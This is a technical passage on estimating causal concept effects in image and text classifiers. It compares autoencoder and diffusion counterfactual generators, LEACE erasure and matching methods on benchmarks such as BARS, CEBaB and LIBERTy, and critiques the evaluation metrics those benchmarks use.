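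### The diagnostic tests

For real photographs, an analyst has no true effect to compare with the estimate. Goyal and colleagues therefore suggest two checks on the autoencoder:

- Treat the class label as the concept. If the classifier is reasonably accurate, changing the label should have a strong effect on the score for that label.
- Give each image a dummy concept by tossing a fair coin. Its effect should be close to zero.

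The first check gave 0.152 and the second 0.003. Goyal and colleagues warn that failing either check suggests that an estimate is seriously wrong, but passing both doesn't show that it is right.

The checks are easy to pass. The conditional difference would pass both, because an accurate classifier gives very different average scores to images with and without the label, and the dummy concept is a coin toss unrelated to anything in the image. Yet in the 60/40 version of BARS, the conditional difference was well above zero for a colour that the classifier ignored. The dummy concept can't reveal this kind of error because it is independent of the class by design.

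The first check also has no clear passing value. In the 99/1 version of BARS, typical bars score close to 1 or 0. If we weight the four combinations of colour and orientation equally, the effects of colour and orientation on the score must add up to about 1. Colour accounts for 0.585, so even a perfect generator would produce an orientation effect of only about 0.415. A label effect of 0.152 could mean that the generator draws the classes poorly, or that the classifier relies mainly on something other than the class.

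A more demanding check would use a feature that correlates with the class but that the classifier is known to ignore. After training the classifier, an analyst could add a faint mark to most of the images in one class, confirm directly that adding or removing the mark doesn't change the scores, and then train the autoencoder with the mark as the concept. An estimated effect well above zero would show that the generator changes other features correlated with the mark when it changes the mark.

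### Generating activations instead of images

The first version of the paper also reports a method that generates new activations, rather than editing existing ones or generating images. It trains the conditional autoencoder on *embeddings*, which are activations from an intermediate layer of the classifier. The analyst encodes an activation to get z, or draws z from the prior, then decodes z with the chosen concept value and feeds the result to h. Activations have fewer dimensions than images, so the autoencoder has less to learn.

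As with erasure, the rest of the network receives an artificial activation, but here it comes from a decoder trained on the activations of real images with a given concept value and class label. In the two-neuron network that stores colour and orientation as (±1, ±1), every red vertical bar has the activation (−1, 1). A well-trained decoder given "red" and "vertical" would produce this point, whereas none of the linear edits along the class averages did. The decoder can also handle a neuron that responds only to green vertical bars, because it doesn't have to move every activation by the same step. However, the analyst needs access to the network's activations and can't check the counterfactual by looking at it. The method also doesn't guarantee that some image would produce the decoded activation.

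Goyal and colleagues compared the versions on images of scenes with an object pasted in. With two randomly chosen scenes, the classifier always learned to ignore the object, so they chose "bathroom" and "shower", the most easily confused pair, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to distinguish them. They always pasted the same object at the same size and position. The table gives the object's effect on the score for "bathroom".

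| Object in bathrooms / showers | True effect | Dec, images | EncDec, images | Dec, activations | EncDec, activations | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.150 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.611 | 0.542 | 0.566 | 0.514 | 0.423 | 0.741 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.584 | 0.520 | 0.557 | 0.498 | 0.376 | 0.711 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.489 | 0.484 | 0.546 | 0.437 | 0.343 | 0.639 |
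| 99% / 50% | 0.226 | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.152 | 0.082 | 0.365 |

Both estimators have an average error of about 0.04 when they generate images. With activations, the error rises to 0.06 for Dec-CaCE and to 0.14 for EncDec-CaCE, which is slightly worse than the conditional difference at 0.12. The conditional difference is always too high, while the activation-based estimates are always too low. TCAV gives 1.000 in the last four rows, although the true effects there range from 0.226 to 0.611.

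Neither version of the paper tests an erased or flipped activation, so the experiments don't directly compare generation with erasure. TCAV is the only baseline that uses a concept direction, and it measures slopes rather than the change in the prediction after an edit. The images would suit a direct comparison because the effect of the pasted object is known. An analyst could apply LEACE or a flip to the same layer of the same classifier and compare each result with that effect.

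## When the generated counterfactual is wrong

A generated image is an ordinary input to the network, but it may differ from the image that the data-generating process would have produced. Goyal and colleagues concede that confounding can affect their autoencoder too, so it might generate cars when an analyst asks for bicycles. They expect the autoencoder to reduce confounding, but probably not to remove it completely.

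### Confounders without labels

A conditional autoencoder learns p(image | concept, label) from observational image data. Even a perfect decoder adjusts only for the class label, so its estimate is guaranteed to equal the causal effect only if there are no other confounders.

Suppose a classifier of face photographs adds 0.5 to its score for make-up and nothing for a smile. Within each class, 60% of smiling people and 30% of the others wear make-up, and smiling doesn't cause anyone to wear it. Nobody labelled make-up, so the decoder doesn't receive it as an input. To reproduce the data, the decoder has to draw make-up on 60% of smiling faces and 30% of the others. So in at least 30% of generated pairs, the smiling face has make-up and its counterpart doesn't. The estimated effect of smiling is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, but the true effect is zero. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't help,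 because this decoder already fits the data perfectly.

If smiling did lead people to wear make-up, 0.15 would be the correct total effect. The photographs could be identical whether or not it did, just as the activations were identical in the two cities with dark patches on the road. An analyst who generates images therefore still has to know something about g.

Pawlowski and colleagues assume that there are no unobserved confounders. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) write in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* that most if not all image generators built on structural causal models rely on this assumption, which probably doesn't hold in real data and can't be tested directly with observational data.

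### Rare combinations

An analyst can label more confounders and pass the labels to the decoder, but each added label divides the data into smaller groups. In the 99/1 version of BARS, only 1% of vertical bars are red. With 10,000 training images, half of them showing vertical bars, the decoder would train on only 50 red vertical bars. Drawing these badly would barely raise its average training loss.

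The estimators depend heavily on images with rare combinations of colour and orientation. Dec-CaCE decodes each code in both colours, so one image in every pair shows a combination that makes up 1% of its class. EncDec-CaCE flips the colour of real bars, 99% of which have the usual colour, so nearly all its counterfactuals show a rare combination. Dec-CaCE was still accurate on BARS, presumably because a decoder can easily combine a colour and an orientation that rarely appeared together in training. If there were no red vertical bars in the training data, the data would not constrain how the decoder generates them, and the result would depend on the network's design.

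Baldness is a harder case. In *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed attributes in CelebA photographs and checked the results with a classifier. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if the classifier finds the attribute where it should be and not elsewhere. An editor based on the pretrained image model Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.866 for changing whether a person looked young, but only 0.039 for baldness, where returning every photograph unchanged would score 0.007. They attribute the failure to the rarity of baldness in the pretraining images.

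A model trained on CelebA itself scored 0.724 for baldness, but it hardly preserved the person. On LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look (0 means identical), its outputs were 0.430 away from the originals, compared with 0.517 for images it generated without seeing the original. The first editor would make a classifier look insensitive to baldness. The second would make the effect of replacing most of the face look like an effect of baldness.

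*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with edits such as changing how many legs an animal has. It describes its rejected images as consistent with a preference for familiar configurations, although some were rejected because they were ambiguous or of poor quality.

### Separating reconstruction error from the effect

An image x with the concept has a plain reconstruction x̂ and a decoded counterfactual x̂′. The EncDec-CaCE result for x is the sum of a reconstruction error, F(x) − F(x̂), and the concept's effect on decoded images, F(x̂) − F(x̂′).

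Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a woman with glasses a score of 0.90 for "woman". Decoding blurs the face, and the reconstruction with glasses scores 0.70. The decoded version without glasses scores 0.65. EncDec-CaCE reports an effect of 0.25, of which 0.20 is reconstruction error and 0.05 comes from the glasses.

Reconstruction error can also hide an effect. Suppose the original image scored 0.60, the decoded image with glasses 0.80, and the decoded image without glasses 0.60. EncDec-CaCE would estimate an effect of zero, although removing the glasses from the decoded image lowers its score by 0.20.

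Averaging over images cancels some of this error. EncDec-CaCE subtracts in the opposite order for images without the concept, so if decoding lowers every score by 0.20 and half the images have the concept, the errors cancel. Error remains for a single photograph, or when decoding affects the two groups differently.

The remedy is to compare x̂′ with x̂ instead of x, which requires decoding one more image. Both images have then passed through the autoencoder, so the comparison no longer includes the reconstruction error. This error can be large. In the CelebA experiments, Vishnubhatla and colleagues say that reconstruction accounts for most of the distance between the original photographs and the counterfactuals from two older types of generator.

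The new comparison, however, measures the effect on a reconstruction, and the network may treat reconstructions differently from photographs. If it recognises glasses by their thin frames and the decoder never produces thin frames, the measured effect will be close to zero. Adding the difference between the two decoded images to the original photograph, as Pawlowski and colleagues do, doesn't remove frames that the decoder can't represent.

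Neither remedy helps if z still encodes the concept, as it probably did on BARS. Analysts should report F(x) − F(x̂) alongside the estimated effect. If this difference is much larger than the effect, the autoencoder's reconstruction changes the network's output more than the concept does.

### Why data don't determine an individual counterfactual

Suppose bars appear on the left or right of the image with equal probability, whatever their colour. Let η be a fair coin toss that comes up "left" or "right". Two drawing programs fit this description:

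- Program A: position = η
- Program B: position = η for red bars, and the opposite of η for green bars

Both programs put half the red bars and half the green bars on the left. This remains true if an experimenter sets the colours, so no collection of images or experiment on new bars can distinguish the programs.

If one red bar on the left had been green, it would still be on the left under program A but on the right under program B. If a network outputs 1 for bars on the left and 0 for bars on the right, changing this bar's colour has an effect of 0 under A and 1 under B.

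The average effect over all bars is zero under both programs, because B moves as many bars to the left as to the right. CaCE avoids this problem because it depends only on the images that each intervention produces. The problem remains for individual effects and for averages over images selected for how they look or how the network classifies them. Under B, for example, turning red bars green has an average effect of 1 over red bars on the left. This weakens the case for using EncDec-CaCE on selected images.

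A conditional autoencoder has the same freedom. If we take a trained one with a standard normal prior and reverse the sign of every entry of z for green bars only, in both the encoder and the decoder, the reconstructions stay the same. So does the penalty, because the prior is symmetric about zero, so the penalty depends on μ only through μ². The training objective is therefore unchanged for every training image. But if the original decoder used positive codes for "left" in both colours, changing a red bar on the left to green now also moves it to the right.

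In practice, an autoencoder probably tends to keep the position, because it uses mostly the same weights for both colours. This tendency is helpful, but it comes from the network rather than from the data.

An analyst needs a further assumption to determine the counterfactual. For a single number, such as the volume of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, Vishnubhatla and colleagues describe the standard assumption that the number always rises (or always falls) as its noise term rises, with its causes held fixed. If the direction is the same for all values of the causes, a person with larger ventricles than 70% of comparable people would keep that rank after an intervention. The analyst must also know the causal graph and assume that the noise terms are independent.

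Program B violates the assumption, because colour reverses the direction. Images have thousands of dimensions and no natural ranking. A related condition based on optimal transport can determine image counterfactuals, but developers can only impose it while training the generator. Even then, the data can't confirm that the condition holds in the world.

### Later generators

Pawlowski and colleagues built *deep structural causal models*, in which a separate learned function generates each variable from its causes and its own noise. For some variables they use normalising flows, which are invertible, so only one noise value could have produced each observation. This makes abduction exact within the model, but it can still be wrong about the world, since program B is invertible too.

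Their framework also allows one attribute to affect another before the image is generated. In an example from Xing and colleagues, patients with more fluid around the lungs (*pleural effusion*) are less mobile, so radiographers more often X-ray them lying down. An intervention on effusion can therefore also change the X-ray view. This is an error only if the analyst wants the direct effect rather than the total effect.

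Another approach uses no concept labels and instead has the generator learn its own factors. It divides the latent code into α, which should influence the classifier's output Y, and β, which covers everything else needed to reproduce the images. The generator is trained both to fit the images well and to increase the mutual information I(α; Y), which measures how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about Y. For a classifier that uses only colour, α should end up controlling colour.

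Because the model draws α and β independently, nothing confounds α within the model, and Y has the same distribution whether α is observed at a value or set to it. But α need not match any human concept. If smiles and make-up usually occur together, one factor may control both, and its effect on Y is then their combined effect.

*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses a related problem by learning several factors at once. An additional network takes the images before and after a change and predicts which factor changed. Training rewards the generator when the prediction is right, which pushes the factors to produce visibly different changes. For a skin-cancer classifier, one factor might change the border of a mole, and another might expose a flaw in the classifier by adding surgical markings. The generator is also trained to reach a requested classifier score, so the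 size of the score change is partly a training target and can't independently measure a concept's effect.

Most recent work uses diffusion models. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes an early diffusion method for generating counterfactuals. As its abduction step, the method runs generation backwards, from image to noise. It then regenerates the image while a classifier guides it towards the new label.

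Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, explain why regenerating the image with a new condition is often not enough. The result may show too little of the requested change, so users apply *guidance*, which samples from

p_ω(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)^ω

This is the ordinary conditional distribution when ω = 1. Suppose two images are equally probable overall and match the condition c with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. The model is 3 times as likely to generate the better match as the other image when ω = 1, and 9 times as likely when ω = 2.

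Because c lists all the attributes, guidance also strengthens those that should stay the same. In one of the face photographs, asking for a smile also made the person look older and added glasses. Xia and colleagues call this *attribute amplification* and address it by using one value of ω for the attributes that should change and another for the rest.

The method was tested on chest X-rays by changing the patient's sex and measuring how much more easily a classifier could read the other attributes from the generated images. The classifier's AUC, a measure of how well it separates two groups, rose by 10.7 points on these attributes with ordinary guidance and by 0.6 points with separate values of ω.

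Amplification is easy to miss when an evaluation only checks whether a disease is still present. If an edit makes a mild disease look severe, a classifier still detects it, so the disease counts as preserved, even though the network under study may give the edited image a very different score.

### Does only the intended attribute change?

Researchers rarely know the true counterfactual of a photograph, so they check the generated one for properties that a counterfactual should have. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) gives formulas for three of these properties. In what follows, T(x, c, c′) is the image that a generator returns when asked to change x from c to c′.

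- Composition: the distance between x and T(x, c, c), which should be zero because the request changes nothing.
- Reversibility: the distance between x and the image obtained by changing c to c′ and back again.
- Effectiveness: how closely a classifier's reading of T(x, c, c′) matches c′.

*Causal-Adapter* (2025) adds *minimality*, the requirement that nothing but the intended attribute differ.

For an autoencoder, T(x, c, c) is the reconstruction x̂, so composition measures the reconstruction error in pixels, while F(x) − F(x̂) measures its effect on the network's output. Sabour and colleagues showed with barely visible alterations that a small pixel distance doesn't guarantee a small change in the output. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (2026) warns that error over a whole image mixes reconstruction error with mistakes about the consequences of an intervention, so sharper images alone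 don't justify a causal interpretation.

*Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests minimality on CANDLE, a set of 12,546 computer-generated images of single objects. Each image has six labelled factors, such as shape, colour and scene, and changing one should leave the other five unchanged. A separate classifier, about 82% accurate on real images, identifies the factors in the counterfactual images.

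| Method | Intended factor changed | Other factors still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Return the original image | 4.6% | 82.0% |
| Return the autoencoder's reconstruction | 6.9% | 76.5% |
| VCI | 19.2% | 34.7% |
| DeepBC | 36.0% | 41.3% |
| CFGNP, the paper's own method | 31.6% | 69.4% |

Passing an image through the autoencoder without requesting a change lowers preservation by 5.5 percentage points. None of the generators makes the intended change in more than 36% of cases. DeepBC is slightly more effective than CFGNP but alters far more of the other factors.

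Results on chest X-rays show the same trade-off. Xing and colleagues used four generators to add or remove pleural effusion, then classified the resulting images with classifiers.

| Generator | Effusion changed as requested | Patient's sex still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical variational autoencoder | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Diffusion model | 33.8% | 97.7% |
| Flow model working on pixels | 49.7% | 97.7% |
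| RadCF, the paper's own flow model | 65.9% | 96.8% |

The autoencoder's 99.1% may look better than it is. Xia and colleagues note that this type of model trains against a classifier's predictions, which can teach it to exaggerate attributes. An analyst who used it to measure the effect of effusion would partly measure the effect of apparent sex. The diffusion model has the opposite fault. If the true effect of effusion on a network's score is 0.6, but the edit works in only a third of the images and has no effect on the rest, the estimated effect is about 0.2.

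A general-purpose image editor given text instructions changed effusion in 78% of a smaller sample, but the patient's sex remained detectable in only 68%.

Partial changes also matter for concepts that vary by degree. Vishnubhatla and colleagues requested larger ventricles in brain scans and compared two ways of using the same generator. The first runs the scan back to noise and regenerates it. The second changes the scan directly, by the difference between the model's predictions for the new and old conditions.

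| Measure | Through noise | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested enlargement achieved | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| Distance from the original after making and undoing the change | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Unstable results among 273 images | 15 | 0 |

When the requested change is zero, the direct method returns the original image exactly, for the same reason that adding the difference between two decoded images does. But it makes less than half of the requested change, so a concept effect calculated from its images would probably be too small unless the analyst measured the actual change.

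*Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) found that all the models it tested failed on minimality. For four brain regions, errors were larger on volumes that should have stayed the same than on the volume the model was supposed to change.

These evaluations also depend on labels. The effectiveness and preservation scores do not reflect changes to an attribute that no classifier measures. The autoencoder with reversed codes for green bars would pass every test if nobody had labelled position, because it reproduces the original when nothing changes, undoes its own changes, and draws the requested colour. Vishnubhatla and colleagues prove more generally that two generators get identical scores on any measure computed from the requested attributes if both produce those attributes exactly. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) likewise has to rely on a proxy for real X-rays, because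 the true causal effects are unknown.

Training classifiers on a deliberately introduced correlation gives more direct evidence about explanations. Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect effusion, strengthening an artificial correlation between effusion and the X-ray view from one classifier to the next. They then changed only the requested view in test images and counted how often the effusion prediction changed. The rate rose from 11% without the correlation to 47% at its strongest. Measuring AUC on real images would not have exposed the problem, since it stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers.

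The classifier trained without the correlation may not have relied on the view, despite the 11%. In the comparison of generators, the original effusion status was still detectable in only 73% of images after RadCF changed the view, so some predictions may have changed because RadCF altered the effusion. The increase from 11% to 47% is better evidence of reliance on the view than either figure alone, if the generator's errors affect all ten classifiers about equally.

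## Erasure, generation and matching tested against known effects in text

A person can write the counterfactual version of a short text, whereas researchers who edit photographs rarely know what the correct counterfactual looks like. The difference between the network's outputs on the original and rewritten texts then gives a reference effect for scoring every method, whether it edits activations or inputs.

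### Reviews rewritten by people

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB from 2,299 restaurant reviews on the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited the reviews, changing one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise), which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect now had the requested value.

Human edits are only approximate counterfactuals. In 176 cases, the collection has two edits of the same review made with the same goal. The star ratings of most of these pairs were within one star of each other, but they did not always match. Even a perfect method would therefore show some error when scored against a single edit.

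The main test used a BERT model that assigns a probability to each of five star ratings, so the effect of an edit is a list of five changes in probability. Abraham and colleagues compared this list with each method's estimate in three ways. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two lists (0 means the same direction, 1 unrelated, 2 opposite). The second measure compares only their overall magnitudes. The third is the ordinary distance between the lists, which reflects both direction and magnitude.

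Besides methods described earlier, they tested three others:

- *Matching* looks for another real review that already has the concept values the edited review should have, and subtracts the two predictions. They included it as a simple baseline.
- *S-Learner* fits a small model that predicts the network's output from the concept values alone, then changes one value. This amounts to adjusting for the labelled concepts.
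- *ConceptSHAP* divides the prediction among concept directions using Shapley values.

| Method | Error in direction | Error in size | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on concept values | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Erasure with INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Conditional difference | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV (slopes) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
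| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Most of the methods did no better than matching. INLP had about the same error in direction, but its error in size was larger than that of a random guess.

INLP misestimates the size of effects partly because it can only remove a concept, so it gives the same estimate whatever the new value is supposed to be. BERT's predicted rating rose by 1.90 stars on average when editors changed the food from bad to good, but by only 1.00 when they removed all mention of bad food. Only two of the six possible changes to an aspect remove it, leaving its value "unknown". INLP has nothing to erase when a review doesn't mention the food and the change is to "good".

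INLP's good result on direction is harder to dismiss, but it depends on the model. It held for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with an error of 0.58, but for GPT-2 the error was 1.00, the same as for a random guess.

The comparison also favours matching and S-Learner because both receive the requested new value of the concept and a classifier's predictions of the other concepts, while INLP, CausaLM and TCAV receive neither. This extra information may explain much of matching's lead.

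### Counterfactuals written by a language model

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, had ChatGPT rewrite the reviews instead. The prompt named the aspect to change and told the model to keep the others fixed. They tested the rewrites on five sentiment models and averaged the three kinds of error:

| Source of the counterfactual | One per review | Ten per review |
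|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with a specially trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on concept values | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| A random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generation clearly beat matching. Gat and colleagues didn't test erasure because matching had already beaten it in the earlier study. The two studies can still be roughly compared, since matching on concept values scored almost the same for BERT in both, so their figures are probably on the same scale. The average error for BERT was 0.71 with INLP and 0.32 with ChatGPT given examples.

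The matching methods had only about 730 reviews to choose from, and these seldom included a good match. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals, their trained encoder could find good matches, and its error fell from 0.52 to 0.09.

They also give a theoretical argument for counterfactuals. They call a method *order-faithful* if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. Any method that uses only observed data can fail this test, because an unobserved confounder can reverse the order of two effects without changing the data, as in the example of the two cities with dark patches on the road. They prove that approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful.

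The second half of the theorem is weaker than it sounds. Its proof shows that the approximate counterfactuals have the same expected prediction as the true ones, but a language model's rewrites meet this condition only if their errors average out, and some errors are likely to be systematic. *RATE* (2024), which measures how properties of a chatbot's answer affect the models that score such answers, observes that rewrites may also alter grammar or tone. It therefore rewrites the rewritten text again to undo the change and compares the two rewrites, so that both texts have passed through the rewriter. Comparing two decoded images removes reconstruction error in the same way.

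Concepts that influence one another are another source of error. In an example from Gat and colleagues, GPT-4 has to rewrite a patient's report of a bad cough and a sore throat so that the cough is milder. The prompt mentions that a cough can affect the throat. One rewrite left the sore throat nearly unchanged, and another eased it. Either could be right for a given patient, but an average over many rewrites is correct only if the throat improves in the right share of them. Gat and colleagues concede that language models may get this share wrong.

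Generation also did best on a second benchmark, where the reference counterfactuals were tweets that GPT-4 had edited to change the writer's apparent age, gender or job. Its average error was 0.39, against 0.59 for the best matching method. But ChatGPT wrote the counterfactuals being tested, so part of the agreement may come from the two models' similar writing styles.

### LIBERTy

The same doubt applies to CEBaB. If people and language models edit a review in similar ways, a model can score well by imitating human editors. Toker and colleagues therefore built LIBERTy, in which the reference counterfactuals come from an explicit causal model. LIBERTy covers three tasks: predicting workplace violence from interviews with nurses, screening CVs, and detecting a disease from a patient's online post.

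For disease detection, the process has four steps:

1. Draw a disease (migraine, sinusitis or influenza) and compute seven symptoms from it with random noise. Each symptom is absent, mild or strong.
2. Draw a *persona*, such as the patient's job and hobby, and a *template*, an outline taken from a real post on Reddit.
3. Have GPT-4o write the post from the symptoms, persona and template, with random sampling switched off.
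4. To create a counterfactual, overwrite one symptom, recompute any symptom that depends on it with the same noise, and have GPT-4o write the post again from the same persona and template.

With sampling switched on, the two posts could differ by chance as well as because of the symptom. Switching it off makes GPT-4o's output less varied, so the persona and template supply the variety instead.

The equation for headache shows how a change passes through the model. With 0 for absent, 1 for mild and 2 for strong, headache is

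0.7 · migraine + 0.4 · sinusitis + 0.3 · light sensitivity + 0.3 · congestion + noise

rounded to a whole number and kept between 0 and 2. Take a patient with sinusitis, strong congestion and no sensitivity to light. If the noise is 0, the sum is 1.0 and the headache is mild. Without congestion the sum is 0.4, so the headache disappears. If the noise is 0.3, the sum falls from 1.3 to 0.7 and the headache remains mild.

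Both patients report the same symptoms, so no one can tell from the post alone which counterfactual is right. Under the model's noise distribution, the headache would disappear for about two in three such patients. Even a rewriter with access to the equations would therefore sometimes be wrong about an individual patient.

### The two measures

*Error distance* is the average of the three kinds of error used for CEBaB. If a change truly moves the probabilities of the three diseases by 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, an estimate with the right direction but half the size has an error of 0.12, while one of the right size with every sign reversed has an error of 0.92.

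*Order-faithfulness* turns the criterion of Gat and colleagues into a score. Two changes to the same text count as a match if the difference between their estimated effects has the same sign as the difference between their true effects. If removing fever truly lowers the influenza score by 0.3 and removing dizziness lowers it by 0.1, estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 are far too large but in the right order. Order-faithfulness is the average share of matches over all classes, pairs of changes and texts. Guessing signs at random would give about 0.5.

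### Results for disease detection

Toker and colleagues tested five models. They trained three (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5) on the task and gave the other two (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o) only instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the generated counterfactuals.

The best matching method used an encoder trained to predict the disease. For each post, the method took the posts with the requested symptom value, found the three with the most similar activations, and averaged the results.

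They ran LEACE only on disease detection, where the concepts can be absent, and only on the three trained models. The published averages for the other methods cover all five models, so the fairer comparison is the average over the three that all methods share:

| Method | Error, as published | Order, as published | Error, three shared models | Order, three shared models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
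| Generated counterfactuals | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matching on predicted symptoms | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

LEACE is well ahead of generation on order in the published averages, but the two are level on the models tested with both. On those models, generation has a somewhat smaller error, entirely because of Qwen-2.5, where its error was 0.59 and LEACE's was 0.87. On T5, LEACE was better on both measures. Matching beat both on all three models.

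Toker and colleagues also tested how well each method ranks the seven symptoms, which form 21 pairs, by their overall importance to a model. LEACE ordered 12 to 14 pairs correctly, depending on the model. Generation ordered 13, 7 and 7 correctly on the three models, and matching with the trained encoder ordered 17 to 19. Erasure did better than generation on this test, though 21 pairs per model is a small sample.

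### How far the LEACE result can be trusted

These figures are weak evidence about erasure in general. According to the appendix, Toker and colleagues fitted the eraser to activations from the last layer but applied it at the embedding layer, where the network first turns words into vectors. LEACE's guarantee covers only the kind of activations it was fitted to. If the code matches this description, the edit may have left the symptom detectable and disturbed other information.

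The second detail is that the paper defines the true effect as the counterfactual prediction minus the original one, but describes the LEACE effect as the original prediction compared with the erased one. If the code subtracts in that order, every LEACE estimate for a removed symptom has the wrong sign. Correcting this would raise the order score from 0.46 to about 0.54 (ignoring ties), still far below matching's score.

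A better test would fit and apply LEACE at the same layer and score it only on changes that remove a symptom. LEACE would probably still make errors because the disease makes the symptoms correlated, as discussed in the earlier sections.

### Why generation did badly

Toker and colleagues argue that a language model edits text by heuristics, without information about the mechanism that produced the text. This did little harm on CEBaB, where the human editors who wrote the reference texts worked in a similar way. LIBERTy's reference texts reflect the actual mechanism, which favors matching because the matched texts come from the same process.

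The part about heuristics fits the disease results poorly. Only light sensitivity and congestion affect another symptom. For the other five, the correct counterfactual changes only that symptom, as an ordinary edit does. Yet generation did worse here than on the nurse interviews (0.47 for error and 0.58 for order) or the CVs (0.52 for both), where concepts influence one another much more. Not knowing the causal graph is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

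Toker and colleagues also tested four prompts on the CVs, with different amounts of causal information. They describe the most detailed one, which names the concepts to keep fixed and those that may change in response, as the best, but their table ranks it third on both measures, with an error of 0.57. A prompt that listed all the concepts without their causal roles had the lowest error, 0.54. The differences are small, and no prompt brought generation close to the best matching method.

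Generation's order score for Llama-3.1 was 0.10, far below what random signs would give, which suggests another cause. Many rewrites may have barely changed the model's prediction, since a difference of exactly zero agrees with neither a positive nor a negative one. Checking how often the rewrites changed the symptom, and how often they changed the prediction, would help to settle this.

Writing style may also affect the results. GPT-4o wrote the training texts, the matched texts and the reference counterfactuals, while Gemini wrote the rewrites under test. A model trained on GPT-4o's prose may respond to Gemini's phrasing in ways unrelated to the symptom.

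### Why matching did well

Matching compares two real inputs, so it needs neither an edited activation nor a generated text. However, the two texts differ in many ways besides the concept. Differences unrelated to the concept add noise, which averages out over many pairs, but differences correlated with it bias the result, as in any adjustment that omits a confounder.

LIBERTy favours matching in this respect. It draws the persona and template independently of the symptoms, so differences in job, hobby or narrative structure add only noise. But real patients with migraines may write about their symptoms in a different style from those with influenza, and a matching method that ignored style would then attribute the effect of style to the symptoms.

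The trained encoder also has an advantage with some models. It is a DeBERTa network trained to predict the disease, and it did best at explaining another DeBERTa network trained for the same task, with an error of 0.18. For GPT-4o the error was 0.46, almost the same as the 0.47 for a method that matched on predicted concept values. On the CVs, generation had the lowest error for GPT-4o, 0.43 against 0.50 for the trained encoder, although the encoder was slightly better on order.

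Matching on a network trained to predict the outcome may pull the estimates towards zero. Such a network tends to place texts with similar predictions close together, so the nearest match may be one for which the prediction hardly changes. Smaller estimates would lower the error when most true effects are small. Shrinking all the estimates by the same factor would not change their order, so the high order scores are the better evidence that the method works here.

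### Objections to synthetic references

The references in LIBERTy are exact only relative to a process that includes GPT-4o, and changing one item in GPT-4o's instructions can alter the text in unplanned ways. In one published pair of CVs, the applicant's socioeconomic status changes from low to medium. Status directly affects only volunteering in the causal model, but the new CV also mentions leading teams and a proven track record. A screening model might well respond to these additions, and the measured effect of status would then include that response.

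Toker and colleagues had 13 people check the texts. The checkers found the intended concept values in 94% of cases overall (100% for the disease posts and 85% for the CVs) and rated the plausibility of the counterfactual pairs at 4.44 out of 5. These results show that the texts are readable and mostly follow their instructions, but they don't rule out incidental changes like those in the CV, which a reader could easily find plausible.

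Toker and colleagues' defence of artificial texts, discussed earlier, justifies using the references to measure how a model responds to these texts. They add that language models now write a growing share of real text. But neither point shows that the best method on LIBERTy will be the best elsewhere, and there is reason to doubt it, because matching did better than generation on LIBERTy but worse on CEBaB.

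An analyst also has to apply the chosen method without the causal model that LIBERTy provides. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), which uses approximate counterfactuals to reduce bias in language models, cites earlier work that recommends checking fairness under several plausible causal models instead of one.

A small set of trusted counterfactuals from the intended application is probably more useful for choosing a method than either benchmark's ranking. A hospital could have clinicians rewrite a few hundred notes, changing one symptom in each, and use them to score erasure, generation and matching. Matching would need enough labelled notes with each value of the symptom that a close match usually exists. For rare combinations of symptoms, a rewritten note might be the only counterfactual available.
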